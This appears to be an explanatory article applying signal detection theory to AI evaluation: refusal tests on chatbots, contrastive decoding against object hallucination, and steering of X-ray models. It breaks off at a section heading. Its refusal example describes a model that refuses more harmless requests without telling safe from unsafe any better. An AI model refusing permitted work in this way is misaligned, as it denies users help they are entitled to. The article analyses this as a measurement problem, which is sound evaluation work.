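# Telling response-bias shifts from discrimination gains when a language model is steered, prompted or fine-tuned

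## Signal detection theory and the question it answers

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing yes/no decisions that rest on uncertain evidence. It separates how well a person or system tells two kinds of case apart from how readily it gives one of the two answers. Most scores mix these together. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s, at first to study how well people detect faint sounds and lights. David Green and John Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard reference. Researchers have since used the theory to study juries, memory tests and radiologists reading X-rays, and in 2026 several groups applied it to large language models.

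Suppose a chatbot refuses 800 of 1,000 unsafe requests in a test, and after its engineers make a change, it refuses 900 of the same requests. The model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may just refuse more of everything, including harmless questions such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The test cannot show which, however many unsafe requests it includes, because refusing is the right answer to all of them. The engineers also need to compare how often the model refuses safe requests before and after the change. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) raise this problem for safety tests of language models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* and use signal detection theory to address it.

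The two explanations call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a tutorial for psychologists, give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Remedies aimed at that willingness would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. A chatbot that only becomes more willing to refuse has shifted in the opposite direction. It catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones, and it is no better at telling them apart.

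### Ways of changing a model, and of looking inside it

A language model converts text into a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next word. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it does these calculations.

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, for instance an instruction to refuse requests that may enable harm. It does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, by training the model further on chosen examples. In steering, a researcher adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction, without changing the weights or the text. These methods can overlap. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steer a model and then train the original to imitate its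 steered copy, which builds the effect of the steering into the weights.

Researchers can also measure more than the model's printed answer. They can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations to test what information the activations carry. They can also compute the logit margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers, such as Yes minus No. It is positive when Yes is more probable, and its size shows by how much. For example, a model can answer No to two questions with margins of −0.1 and −6, which a count of answers would treat alike.

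### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory divides cases into signal cases, where the positive response is right, and noise cases, where it is wrong. The analyst has to specify which response counts as positive. Gupta and Tanwisuth treat refusing as positive, so unsafe requests are the signal cases and safe requests are the noise cases. The hit rate, H, is then the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The share of unsafe requests that it does not refuse is 1 − H, so H and FA contain all the information in a set of yes/no answers.

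Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, such as how loud a tone seemed or how familiar a face looked. For a model, the evidence might be the logit margin in favour of refusing. Some unsafe requests (the signal cases) look innocent and some safe ones (the noise cases) look alarming, so the evidence forms two overlapping distributions, with the signal distribution higher on average. The decision-maker gives the positive response whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the proportion of the signal distribution above that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of the noise distribution above it.

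Both rates rise as the threshold falls. The model can refuse more unsafe requests without refusing more safe ones only if its distributions for the two kinds of request overlap less.

If an intervention adds the same amount of evidence to every case, safe and unsafe, the hit and false-alarm rates change exactly as they would if the threshold had dropped by that amount. Researchers can't distinguish the two changes using the answers alone. But both count as a shift in response bias (a tendency toward one answer whatever the case), since neither helps the model separate safe cases from unsafe ones. Researchers can therefore add one constant to every logit margin and check whether the intervention improves the scores more than that does.

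### d′, c and the area under the curve

The standard measures need one mathematical tool, the function z, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A proportion of .50 becomes 0, .84 becomes about 1, and .16 becomes about −1. Its inverse, Φ, turns standard deviations back into proportions. Sensitivity and criterion are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

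Both d′ and c follow from a model in which noise and signal are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and d′. The share of noise above the threshold λ is Φ(−λ), so z(FA) = −λ. The share of signal above it is Φ(d′ − λ), so z(H) = d′ − λ. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) leaves d′, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Averaging the two z-scores and changing the sign gives c = λ − d′/2, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the means. When c = 0, the decision-maker favors neither response. A negative c means a bias toward the positive response, so if refusal is the positive response, a model with a lower c refuses more readily.

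A third measure takes in every threshold at once. Slide the threshold from one end of the scale to the other, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each position, and the points trace a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it, the AUC, runs from .5 for a model that cannot separate the cases at all to 1 for one that separates them perfectly. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen signal case carries more evidence than a randomly chosen noise case. With equal spreads, the difference between two such cases has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and so

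AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

In the chatbot example, suppose the company also tests 1,000 safe requests, and the chatbot initially refuses 200 of them. Either of two changes would raise the number of unsafe requests it catches from 800 to 900. Change A would also raise the number of safe requests it refuses to 340, while change B would leave that number at 200.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | AUC | Accuracy, 50% unsafe | Accuracy, 90% unsafe |
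|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | .88 | .80 | .80 |
| Change A | .90 | .34 | 1.69 | −0.43 | .88 | .78 | .88 |
| Change B | .90 | .20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | .93 | .85 | .89 |

Change A does little except make the model more ready to refuse. The criterion falls by 0.43, while sensitivity moves by 0.01, a difference due to rounding in the chosen rates. Change B produces a real gain in sensitivity. A company that tested only unsafe requests would see the refusal rate improve from 80% to 90% in both cases.

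Accuracy does not rescue the company. On a balanced test, change A makes the model look slightly worse, with accuracy falling from .80 to .78. If nine in ten test cases are unsafe, the same change on the same model raises accuracy from .80 to .88. Nothing about the model differs between those two columns, only the mix of cases. Stanislaw and Todorov list the other common scores with the same fault, among them the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which change A lowers from .60 to .56. (Where the threshold ought to sit is a separate matter, and depends on the costs of each error and on how common unsafe requests really are.)

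Under change B, the criterion c fell from 0 to −0.22, but the false-alarm rate did not change, so the threshold stayed where it was relative to the safe requests. The criterion fell because it is measured from the midpoint between the safe and unsafe distributions, which moved when the unsafe requests produced more evidence. A change in c alongside a change in d′ therefore does not show that the model has a new bias toward refusal. Looking at both rates and both measures is safer than relying on c alone.

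### Why one pair of rates can mislead

All of this holds only if the two distributions are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that neither condition can be tested with yes/no answers, and that equal spread is the more doubtful assumption. When the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold, so it is no longer free of response bias.

If noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a signal has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, a threshold of 1 produces a hit rate of .75 and a false-alarm rate of .16, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.67. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the rates to .91 and .50 and reduces d′ to 1.33, although the distributions have not changed. An analyst who saw only the rates would report that the model had lost a third of a standard deviation of sensitivity. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 has the opposite effect, so a model that merely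 refuses less readily appears to have become better at spotting unsafe requests.

If the signal has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is λ, the formula for d′ gives μ/σ + λ(1 − 1/σ). The threshold term disappears only when σ = 1. Otherwise d′ changes with the threshold, and whether it rises or falls as λ increases depends on which distribution is wider. Researchers can measure the ratio of the two standard deviations in a language model much as they can in people, and they have no good reason to assume it is 1.

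The error can be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example, based on the pattern in a real memory experiment, in which Tim has a better memory than John but scores worse. Each studies 1,000 objects and must then pick them out from 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 of the old objects but also calls 500 new ones old, which gives him a d′ of 1.28. John has 800 hits and 150 false alarms, for a d′ of 1.88, and he also scores higher on every other measure in common use. When Tim applies a standard as strict as John's, he gets 850 hits and only 100 false alarms, which beats John on both counts and raises his own d′ to 2.32.

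The agreement among measures in this example is worrying, because researchers often compute a result several ways to show that it is robust, and here that would have added confidence to a wrong answer. More data would not have helped either, since the fault is a bias and not random noise, and a bigger sample only makes a false finding more likely. *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008) presents large simulations of experiments that compare two conditions by d′, percent correct and two other scores taken from one pair of rates. The rate of false findings, where the test reports a difference in sensitivity that does not exist, was often unacceptably high. It was lowest where the measure suited the actual distributions.

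The remedy is to collect more than one point on the ROC curve. Experiments with people usually do this by asking for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Six confidence levels give five thresholds and so five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. If the distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line whose slope is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation. A slope of 1 means equal spreads. The area under the ROC curve is then Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)). In the example above, the slope is 0.67 and the intercept is 1.33, so the area is .87 regardless of the threshold. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* (2006) compares several methods on the same confidence data and finds that area measures of sensitivity and bias are the most consistent, which is some evidence for preferring them in practice.

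This ought to be easier for language models than for people, because the logit margin is already a graded score. A researcher can move the threshold across a set of margins and draw the whole curve without querying the model again. This requires access to the model's probabilities. If a company's product returns only text, the researcher has to ask for ratings or use forced choice, in which each trial shows one signal case and one noise case and asks which is which. Forced choice doesn't involve a threshold. Tim would get 87.8% of such trials right and John 78.9%, which is the correct order. But forced choice is a different task from the one the company cares about, since a model might reliably identify the unsafe request in a pair and still answer that request when it arrives alone.

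Despite these limitations, Brady and colleagues recommend d′ as the default for researchers who have only yes/no data, because measured ROC curves are closer to the shape d′ implies than to the shape percent correct implies. They also ask researchers to publish hit and false-alarm rates so that others can redo the calculations under different assumptions.

### Extreme rates, small samples and "no change"

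Models that have had a lot of safety training can refuse every unsafe request in a test. The formula then fails because z(1) is infinite. It also fails for a model that never refuses a safe request, because z(0) is negative infinity. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of signal cases and the number of noise cases, before the rates are calculated. Its advocates apply it to all the data, whether or not a rate is extreme.

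Suppose a model refuses all of 50 unsafe requests and 10 of 50 safe ones. The corrected hit and false-alarm rates are 50.5/51 and 10.5/51, which give a d′ of 3.15. With 500 requests of each kind and the same uncorrected rates of 100% and 20%, d′ is 3.93, though the model could be identical in the two tests. Near the ceiling, d′ depends heavily on the number of test cases, so comparing such values across tests of different sizes is unwise.

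An alternative is to adjust only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two methods in simulations where the true d′ was known. The log-linear correction was usually closer and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) method could err in either direction. Neither was reliable when the threshold was far from neutral. With a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of .95, the 1/(2N) method gave an average estimate of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. So an intervention that makes a model refuse nearly everything can seem to reduce its sensitivity purely because of the correction, even when the equal-variance model is exactly right.

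Estimates of d′ are also subject to ordinary sampling error. The variance of an estimated z(H) is roughly H(1 − H)/(nφ²), where n is the number of signal cases and φ is the height of the normal curve at z(H). The same formula applies to z(FA), using the false-alarm rate and the noise cases. For the baseline chatbot, 100 requests of each kind give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 around its d′ of 1.68, while the whole benefit of change B was 0.44. With 15 of each kind, the interval is about ±1.0, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. Some studies do use samples that small. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran three commercial models on 28 to 30 requests to save money, compared with 850 for the open models in their refusal analysis.

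This matters most when a researcher claims that an intervention moved only the criterion. The usual evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is a test that found no significant difference. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe moving the criterion "without a significant change in sensitivity". Such a result can mean that sensitivity hardly moved, or that the sample was too small to detect a change. If the company measured the baseline and change A on 100 requests of each kind, and drew fresh requests for each run, the estimated change in d′ would be 0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.57 to +0.59. That interval includes gains larger than the one from change B.

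Showing that two values are practically equal requires an equivalence test, in which a meaningful difference is assumed unless the data rule it out. The researcher chooses the smallest change that would matter, say 0.2 in d′, and conventionally checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies wholly between −0.2 and +0.2. The threshold is a judgment, and researchers should make it before they see the results. Around the baseline, 0.2 corresponds to an AUC difference of between .02 and .03. With 100 requests of each kind, the interval runs from −0.47 to +0.50 and the test fails. With 1,000 of each, it runs from −0.14 to +0.16 and the test passes. Using the same requests before and after the change and analysing them as pairs will usually narrow the interval further.

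An equivalence test on d′ accounts only for sampling error. If the two distributions have unequal spreads, d′ can stay the same when their true separation changes, or change when it doesn't, so the test result can be misleading even when d′ is estimated very precisely.

### The same dispute over police line-ups

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses debated this question years before it came up for language models. Police can show a witness all the faces in a line-up together (a simultaneous line-up) or one at a time (a sequential one). For decades researchers compared the two by the diagnosticity ratio, which is the hit rate (how often witnesses identify a guilty suspect) divided by the false-alarm rate (how often they identify an innocent one). Sequential line-ups had the higher ratio, and as Brady and colleagues recount, many police departments changed their procedures as a result.

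*Identifying the Culprit* (National Research Council, 2014) notes that the ratio rises with the likelihood that an identified person is guilty, which makes it attractive to anyone who mainly fears a wrongful identification. But it also rises whenever witnesses become more cautious. The baseline chatbot's ratio is .80/.20, or 4. If its threshold is raised until it refuses only 5% of safe requests, with the evidence unchanged, the hit rate falls to about .52 and the ratio climbs to about 10. By this measure the model would be two and a half times as good, even though it would let through nearly half of the unsafe requests.

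*Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) compared simultaneous and sequential line-ups by their ROC curves. In this analysis the advantage of sequential line-ups disappeared, and simultaneous line-ups, if anything, did better. Seeing the faces one at a time had mostly made witnesses less willing to pick anybody.

Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reviewed objections to ROC analysis from defenders of the diagnosticity ratio. One was that a witness has three options (to pick the suspect, to pick one of the innocent "fillers", or to reject the line-up) and that an ROC curve reduces these to two. Rotello and Chen replied that the diagnosticity ratio does the same. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the ratio, but it does not show that the reduction is harmless. The same issue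 arises with chatbots, which can ask for clarification or give partial, safe help. Gupta and Tanwisuth count all such responses as non-refusals when they compute d′, and study the finer categories separately.

James Lampinen, another critic, had simulated witnesses with identical memories and found that their ROC curves differed between a six-person line-up and a "showup", in which the witness sees one suspect alone. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulation across the full range of thresholds. The curves differed, but the gap in area typically appeared only in the fourth decimal place, while a true difference of 1 in d′ was easy to see. The critics' case looks weak on this point. The National Research Council's committee was less committed to either side and said that many other tools for evaluating yes/no classifiers were worth considering.

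The most instructive objection to ROC analysis came from Gary Wells and colleagues, who reanalysed an experiment comparing fair line-ups, where the fillers resemble the culprit, with biased ones, where they do not. Fair line-ups had the larger area under the ROC curve when only identifications of innocent suspects counted as false alarms, but biased line-ups had the larger area when identifications of fillers counted too. Wells took this reversal as evidence against ROC analysis. Rotello and Chen replied that the two curves measure different things, because the area describes how well witnesses separate whichever two groups the analyst plots. They added that courts care about separating guilty suspects from innocent ones.

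Any d′ or AUC computed for a language model depends on the test cases as well as the model. On a test that mixes harmful and safe requests, a mediocre model will score well if the safe ones ask for cake recipes. The same model, with the same weights and prompt, will score much worse if they are harmless questions that mention poisons and weapons. A before-and-after comparison is therefore fair only when both the harmful and the safe requests stay the same.

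## Object hallucination: decoding methods that raise the share of yes answers

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text, sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. This error is called object hallucination. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to reduce it without retraining the model, and have tested these methods largely with yes/no questions about what a picture contains. Critics argue that the best-known family of methods, contrastive decoding, mostly makes models answer yes more often.

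### The POPE questions

The standard set of questions is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced by Li, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with objects labelled by people, and wrote six questions for each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about an object in the photograph, and half are about an absent one. POPE's three versions differ in how they select the absent objects. The random version picks them at random, the popular version uses the most common objects in the collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a keyboard when the photograph shows a laptop. Researchers also use POPE questions about photographs from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA.

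Li and colleagues wanted an alternative to CHAIR, an older measure of invented objects in a model's captions, because its results depend heavily on the wording of the caption request. When they asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were invented, compared with 18.8% for "a brief description". Yes/no questions gave steadier results, but those results also depend on the model's answer threshold, so Li and colleagues reported how often each model said yes. LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions in every version of the test. It therefore identified nearly all the objects that were present, but only 51% to 54% of its answers were right.

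Here yes is the positive response, and the questions about objects that are present are the signal cases. A false alarm is an invented object. Since exactly half of the questions are signal cases, accuracy and the share of yes answers together determine both rates:

H = accuracy + yes share − ½

FA = yes share − accuracy + ½

Many papers report only accuracy and the yes share, but d′ and c follow from them.

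### How contrastive decoding works

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the version that most later work builds on, usually shortened to VCD. To produce each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), it does the following:

1. Run the model on the real picture and record its logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for each possible next token.
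2. Run it again on a copy of the picture blurred with random noise.
3. Combine the two sets as (1 + α) × real − α × noisy. With the usual setting, α = 1, this is twice the real logits minus the noisy ones.
4. Discard every token whose probability on the real picture is less than a tenth of the top token's. This is the plausibility constraint.
5. Draw the next token at random from those that remain, according to their new probabilities.

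The method assumes that a model relies more on what is usually true when the image is degraded. In Leng and colleagues' example, the model becomes more likely to call a black banana yellow or green as the noise increases. Subtracting the noisy logits should remove this effect and leave the part of the output that depends on the image. Two later methods change only the degraded run. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gives the model a misleading instruction, for instance that it is a confused object detector, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that the model attends to least.

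Leng and colleagues reported that VCD "significantly mitigates the object hallucination issue", with accuracy gains of up to 5.8 percentage points on POPE. Their results for LLaVA-1.5 fit this description poorly. On the adversarial COCO questions, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%, but the false-alarm rate implied by their precision and recall also rose, from 15% to 22%. The model said yes to more absent objects, and its accuracy improved because it also missed fewer real ones. With InstructBLIP on the random version of POPE, the hit rate stayed at 79% while the false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 10%, which a change of threshold alone could not produce.

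### Why the subtraction favours yes

For a yes/no question, the whole calculation comes down to the logit margin, Yes minus No. If the margin is m on the real picture and m′ on the degraded one, contrastive decoding replaces m with

m + α(m − m′)

So if degrading the picture tends to lower the margin, the method tends to raise it. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that noise lowers the margin. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 39.2% of the time with the real picture and 28.2% with the noisy one. They explain that the model can no longer detect the object, so it answers no. The degraded run was supposed to induce hallucinations, but it mostly made the model miss objects that were there.

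They then compared VCD with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token. The last four columns are calculated from their accuracies and yes shares.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes share | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | .76 | .02 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | .85 | .08 | 2.46 | 0.19 |
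| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | .85 | .23 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | .91 | .35 | 1.74 | −0.49 |

VCD lowered the criterion on both sets. This helped on COCO, where the model had been too reluctant to say yes, and hurt on GQA, where it already said yes more than half the time. Sensitivity (d′) did not rise on either set. It fell on COCO, though this may not be a real loss if the distributions for present and absent objects have unequal spreads.

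Yin and colleagues also built two methods that cannot improve a model's visual perception. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed a no to a yes whenever no was only slightly more probable, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold for yes. On the random COCO questions, the two methods reached 87.6% and 89.6% accuracy, against 88.6% for VCD. On the adversarial GQA questions, the second method cut accuracy to 76.4%.

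### The plausibility constraint

InstructBLIP's lower false-alarm rate probably has another cause, which is that Leng and colleagues sampled tokens at random both with and without VCD. Yin and colleagues give the example of a question about a cell phone that is not in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gives No a probability of 91.2% and Yes 8.8%, so greedy decoding always answers no, while random sampling answers yes about one time in eleven. VCD's plausibility constraint discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. The cutoff here is 9.12%, which rules out Yes, so the answer is always no.

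On a yes/no question, the constraint removes the less likely answer whenever the margin is larger than about 2.3 in either direction. Sampling then gives the same answer as greedy decoding on all but the close questions. This raises the d′ of the answers because there are fewer random draws, which act like extra noise on the evidence. But it only recovers the discrimination that sampling had lost, and switching to greedy decoding gives the same benefit. Greedy decoding scored 87.1% on the random COCO questions, against 83.6% for sampling.

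Yin and colleagues tested the constraint alone, without the second run or the subtraction. On the random COCO questions, the constraint raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, and full VCD raised it to 87.8%. The implied d′ was 2.16 for plain sampling, 2.39 with the constraint alone and 2.37 with full VCD. So the constraint accounted for all of the gain in sensitivity, and the subtraction added only a shift in c, from 0.51 to 0.18. Across all nine question sets (three versions for each of three collections), the difference in d′ between VCD and the constraint alone ranged from −0.10 to +0.13 and averaged close to zero. VCD had a slightly higher d′ on all three GQA sets, but each difference is within sampling error.

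### Replacing the contrast with a constant

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested the threshold explanation more directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They recorded LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin m on all 9,000 COCO questions, dropped the contrastive term, and added the same constant b to every margin, so that the model answers yes if m + b is above zero. They tried values of b from −6 to 6. Accuracy was highest at b = +0.84, where it reached 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding (b = 0) and 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method.

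Adding the same constant to every margin doesn't change their order, so the ROC curve and the AUC stay the same. For example, adding 0.84 to margins of 1.2 and 0.3 gives 2.04 and 1.14, which still differ by 0.9. The only answers that change are those with margins between −0.84 and 0, which go from no to yes. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.84 on the original margins would give the same gain in accuracy, because the zero threshold used by greedy decoding is too strict for these questions.

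The comparison shows that a gain of this size on POPE is not evidence of better discrimination, since a change that cannot affect discrimination produces a larger one. Contrastive decoding may still affect discrimination, because the contrastive term differs from question to question and so can change how the cases are ranked, for better or worse. The direct check is to compute the AUC of the contrastive margins or add a separately tuned constant to them. A rougher check is to estimate d′ from the accuracies and yes shares, which gives 2.31 for greedy decoding, 2.32 for ICD, 2.23 for SID and 2.08 for VCD.

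Bendre and colleagues chose the constant by its accuracy on the same 9,000 questions for which they report the result, while the contrastive methods ran at their usual settings. This favours the constant, but probably not by much. One adjustable number leaves little room to overfit 9,000 answers, and the constant leads SID by about one percentage point, while the standard error of each accuracy is roughly a third of a point. The larger problem is that the best value depends on the questions. On the adversarial GQA set, where this model already answers yes too often, adding 0.84 would probably lower accuracy. Choosing the constant on half of the pictures and scoring it on the other half would deal with the overfitting, but the chosen value could still be wrong for other sets of questions.

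Bendre and colleagues also made a second comparison, which largely avoids the objection. They calculated each method's average shift in the margin and applied that shift to every question. Calculating the average does not require knowing the right answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Average shift | Accuracy with that shift as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | +1.23 | 86.48% |
| SID | 85.89% | +0.63 | 86.43% |
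| ICD | 85.04% | −0.25 | 84.93% |

VCD and SID scored higher when every question got the same shift, while ICD scored a tenth of a point lower. For VCD and SID, then, varying the shift between questions, which was meant to carry the information about the picture, lowered scores overall at these thresholds.

Bendre and colleagues also compared how much VCD raised the margin for invented and real objects, using only questions to which the model answered yes. The average increase was 3.32 for invented objects and 3.60 for real ones. Ranking the questions by their shift separated the two groups with an AUC of .523, barely better than chance. One reason is that the model can still partly tell from the noisy picture whether the object is there, so the subtraction cancels some of the useful signal.

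Bendre and colleagues' case against SID is weaker. SID's shifts averaged +1.61 for invented objects and +3.11 for real ones, with an AUC of .691. They dismiss this because both shifts push towards yes. But subtracting the same amount from every margin doesn't change how well the margins separate real objects from invented ones, and if that amount is 2.4, SID lowers the average margin for invented objects and raises it for real ones. Its shifts therefore carry some information about whether the object is there, although they are noisy, and whether an object was invented explains less than 3% of their variation.

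### Correcting the yes ratio openly

Correcting a model that says yes too often or too rarely is useful, and some researchers explicitly aim to do so. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, report the distance between a model's yes share and 50% alongside its accuracy. A next-token prediction can be read from any of a model's layers, and their method reads it from the layer with the lowest "energy", a score computed from the size of the logits. This is usually the second-last layer. Compared with greedy decoding, the method raised accuracy by 4.82 points on average and reduced the distance from 50% by 8.81 points.

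LLaVA-1.5 gained most on the adversarial GQA questions, where its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 79.6% as its yes share fell from 76.6% to 58.1%. The implied criterion moved from −0.97 to −0.30, while d′ rose only from 1.57 to 1.73, a difference that sampling error could explain. Most of the ten-point gain therefore came from the change in criterion. On the popular COCO questions, where greedy decoding was already within 3 points of an even split, the new method moved the yes share further from 50% and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.8%. Liu and colleagues compared their method with other decoding methods but not with a constant, which would be the natural baseline for a method with this aim.

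Their baseline also shows how much the threshold depends on the set-up, so a constant tuned in one laboratory could easily be wrong in another. Yin and colleagues tested the same model on the same version of the GQA questions, also with greedy decoding, and got a yes share of 54.0%, more than 20 points below that baseline. The d′ values are fairly close (1.77 for Yin and colleagues and 1.57 for the baseline), but the criteria are −0.15 and −0.97. Differences in the prompt or the software may be responsible.

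### Multiple choice and free description

The best evidence for contrastive decoding comes from tests without a yes/no answer. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models 2,000 photographs and asked which one of five objects was in each. They asked each question with the options in five different orders, so that a preference for one letter would not matter. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 71.1% right on its own, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD and 81.5% with SID. It reached 83.1% with AvisC, whose degraded run uses the parts of the picture that attract unusually high attention. On all four models tested, SID and AvisC beat the baseline and VCD fell below it.

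A bias towards yes can't produce these gains, but less random sampling could. Chen and colleagues sampled every answer. When the degraded run gives the five options similar logits, the formula roughly doubles the gaps between the model's original logits, so the model picks its top-ranked option more often even if the ranking has not changed. Greedy decoding would have the same effect without the extra computation. The ranking did change in some cases, since tripling α lowered SID's accuracy to 77.2%, which sharper sampling alone would be unlikely to do. The scores of ICD and AvisC rose with α, which either reranking or sharper sampling could explain. A greedy baseline would help to distinguish the two.

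Chen and colleagues also ran POPE, and SID improved discrimination in their results. VCD added 2.3 points to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and d′ fell from 2.05 to 1.99. SID added 4.0 points to the hit rate and 0.8 to the false-alarm rate, and d′ rose to 2.13. Chen and colleagues class SID with VCD as a method that gains through a bias towards yes, because SID raised both rates, but both can also rise when a model discriminates better and says yes more readily.

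Free description has no yes/no threshold either, but a model can still be more or less willing to mention objects, and one that names fewer will usually invent fewer. With Liu and colleagues' method, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with at least one invented object fell from 17.8% to 12.2%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 5.4% to 9.4%, so the captions probably named far fewer objects. A fair test therefore also has to count the real objects that a description includes, as Chen and colleagues did. In their results, SID lowered the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 10.6% to 8.0% and slightly raised coverage of real objects, from 50.7% to 52.2%. ICD showed a smaller improvement of the same kind, and VCD made almost no difference to the invented share.

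These descriptions also came from random sampling, as did those in the original VCD paper. In that paper, another AI model, GPT-4V, rated LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at 4.15 out of 10 with VCD and 3.23 without. Bendre and colleagues included greedy decoding in their test of 500 COCO photographs. The table gives the share of captions with at least one invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
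|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

SID helps LLaVA-1.5 a little more than the constraint does, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result. On the two newer models, the constraint alone does clearly better than either contrastive method, and greedy decoding does best on all three. When Yin and colleagues applied the subtraction to greedy decoding, which has no random sampling, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. Liu and colleagues also found VCD worse than greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5. For InstructBLIP, they found that VCD reduced the invented share of mentioned objects from 13.3% to 11.8%, but raised the share of captions with at least one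 invented object from 26.8% to 30.6%.

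## Steering image-reading models for pneumonia and building damage

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's scores after they are computed. Steering changes the activations earlier, so it could affect what information the model extracts from an image as well as how readily it says yes. One 2026 study steered models that judged whether a child's chest X-ray showed pneumonia, and another steered a model that judged which buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. Steering moved the decision threshold in both studies. This was the aim of the building study, but in the X-ray study it looked at first like better diagnosis.

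### Three directions for reading an X-ray

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, steered three small open models. One was MedGemma 1.5 4B, a general medical model that Google introduced in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The others, NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B and Stanford's CheXOne-3B, specialise in chest X-rays. The test set had 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 normal ones. Farina and colleagues asked each model whether the patient had pneumonia and requested only Yes or No. They computed a score from the logits of Yes and No at the point where the answer would begin, instead of reading the model's text, and counted a score above 0.5 as a diagnosis of pneumonia. Yes is the positive response, and the pneumonia X-rays are the signal cases.

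To build a steering vector, they recorded activations for 30 positive and 30 negative examples and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. This recipe is called contrastive activation addition. They used three kinds of example:

- **Pneumonia text:** statements that affirm pneumonia, against statements that deny it.
- **Image-conditioned:** X-rays with pneumonia, against normal X-rays. The question was the same for all of them, so only the pictures differed.
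- **Answer bias:** affirmative prompts, against negative ones, with no medical contrast. This direction was a control, to show how much a model could gain from a push towards yes.

At the fixed threshold of 0.5, steering seemed to help MedGemma. Its F1, a common summary of hits and false alarms, rose from .576 to .868 with the pneumonia-text direction and to .859 with the image-conditioned one. But the answer-bias direction raised it slightly more, to .873.

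### How a lower threshold raises F1

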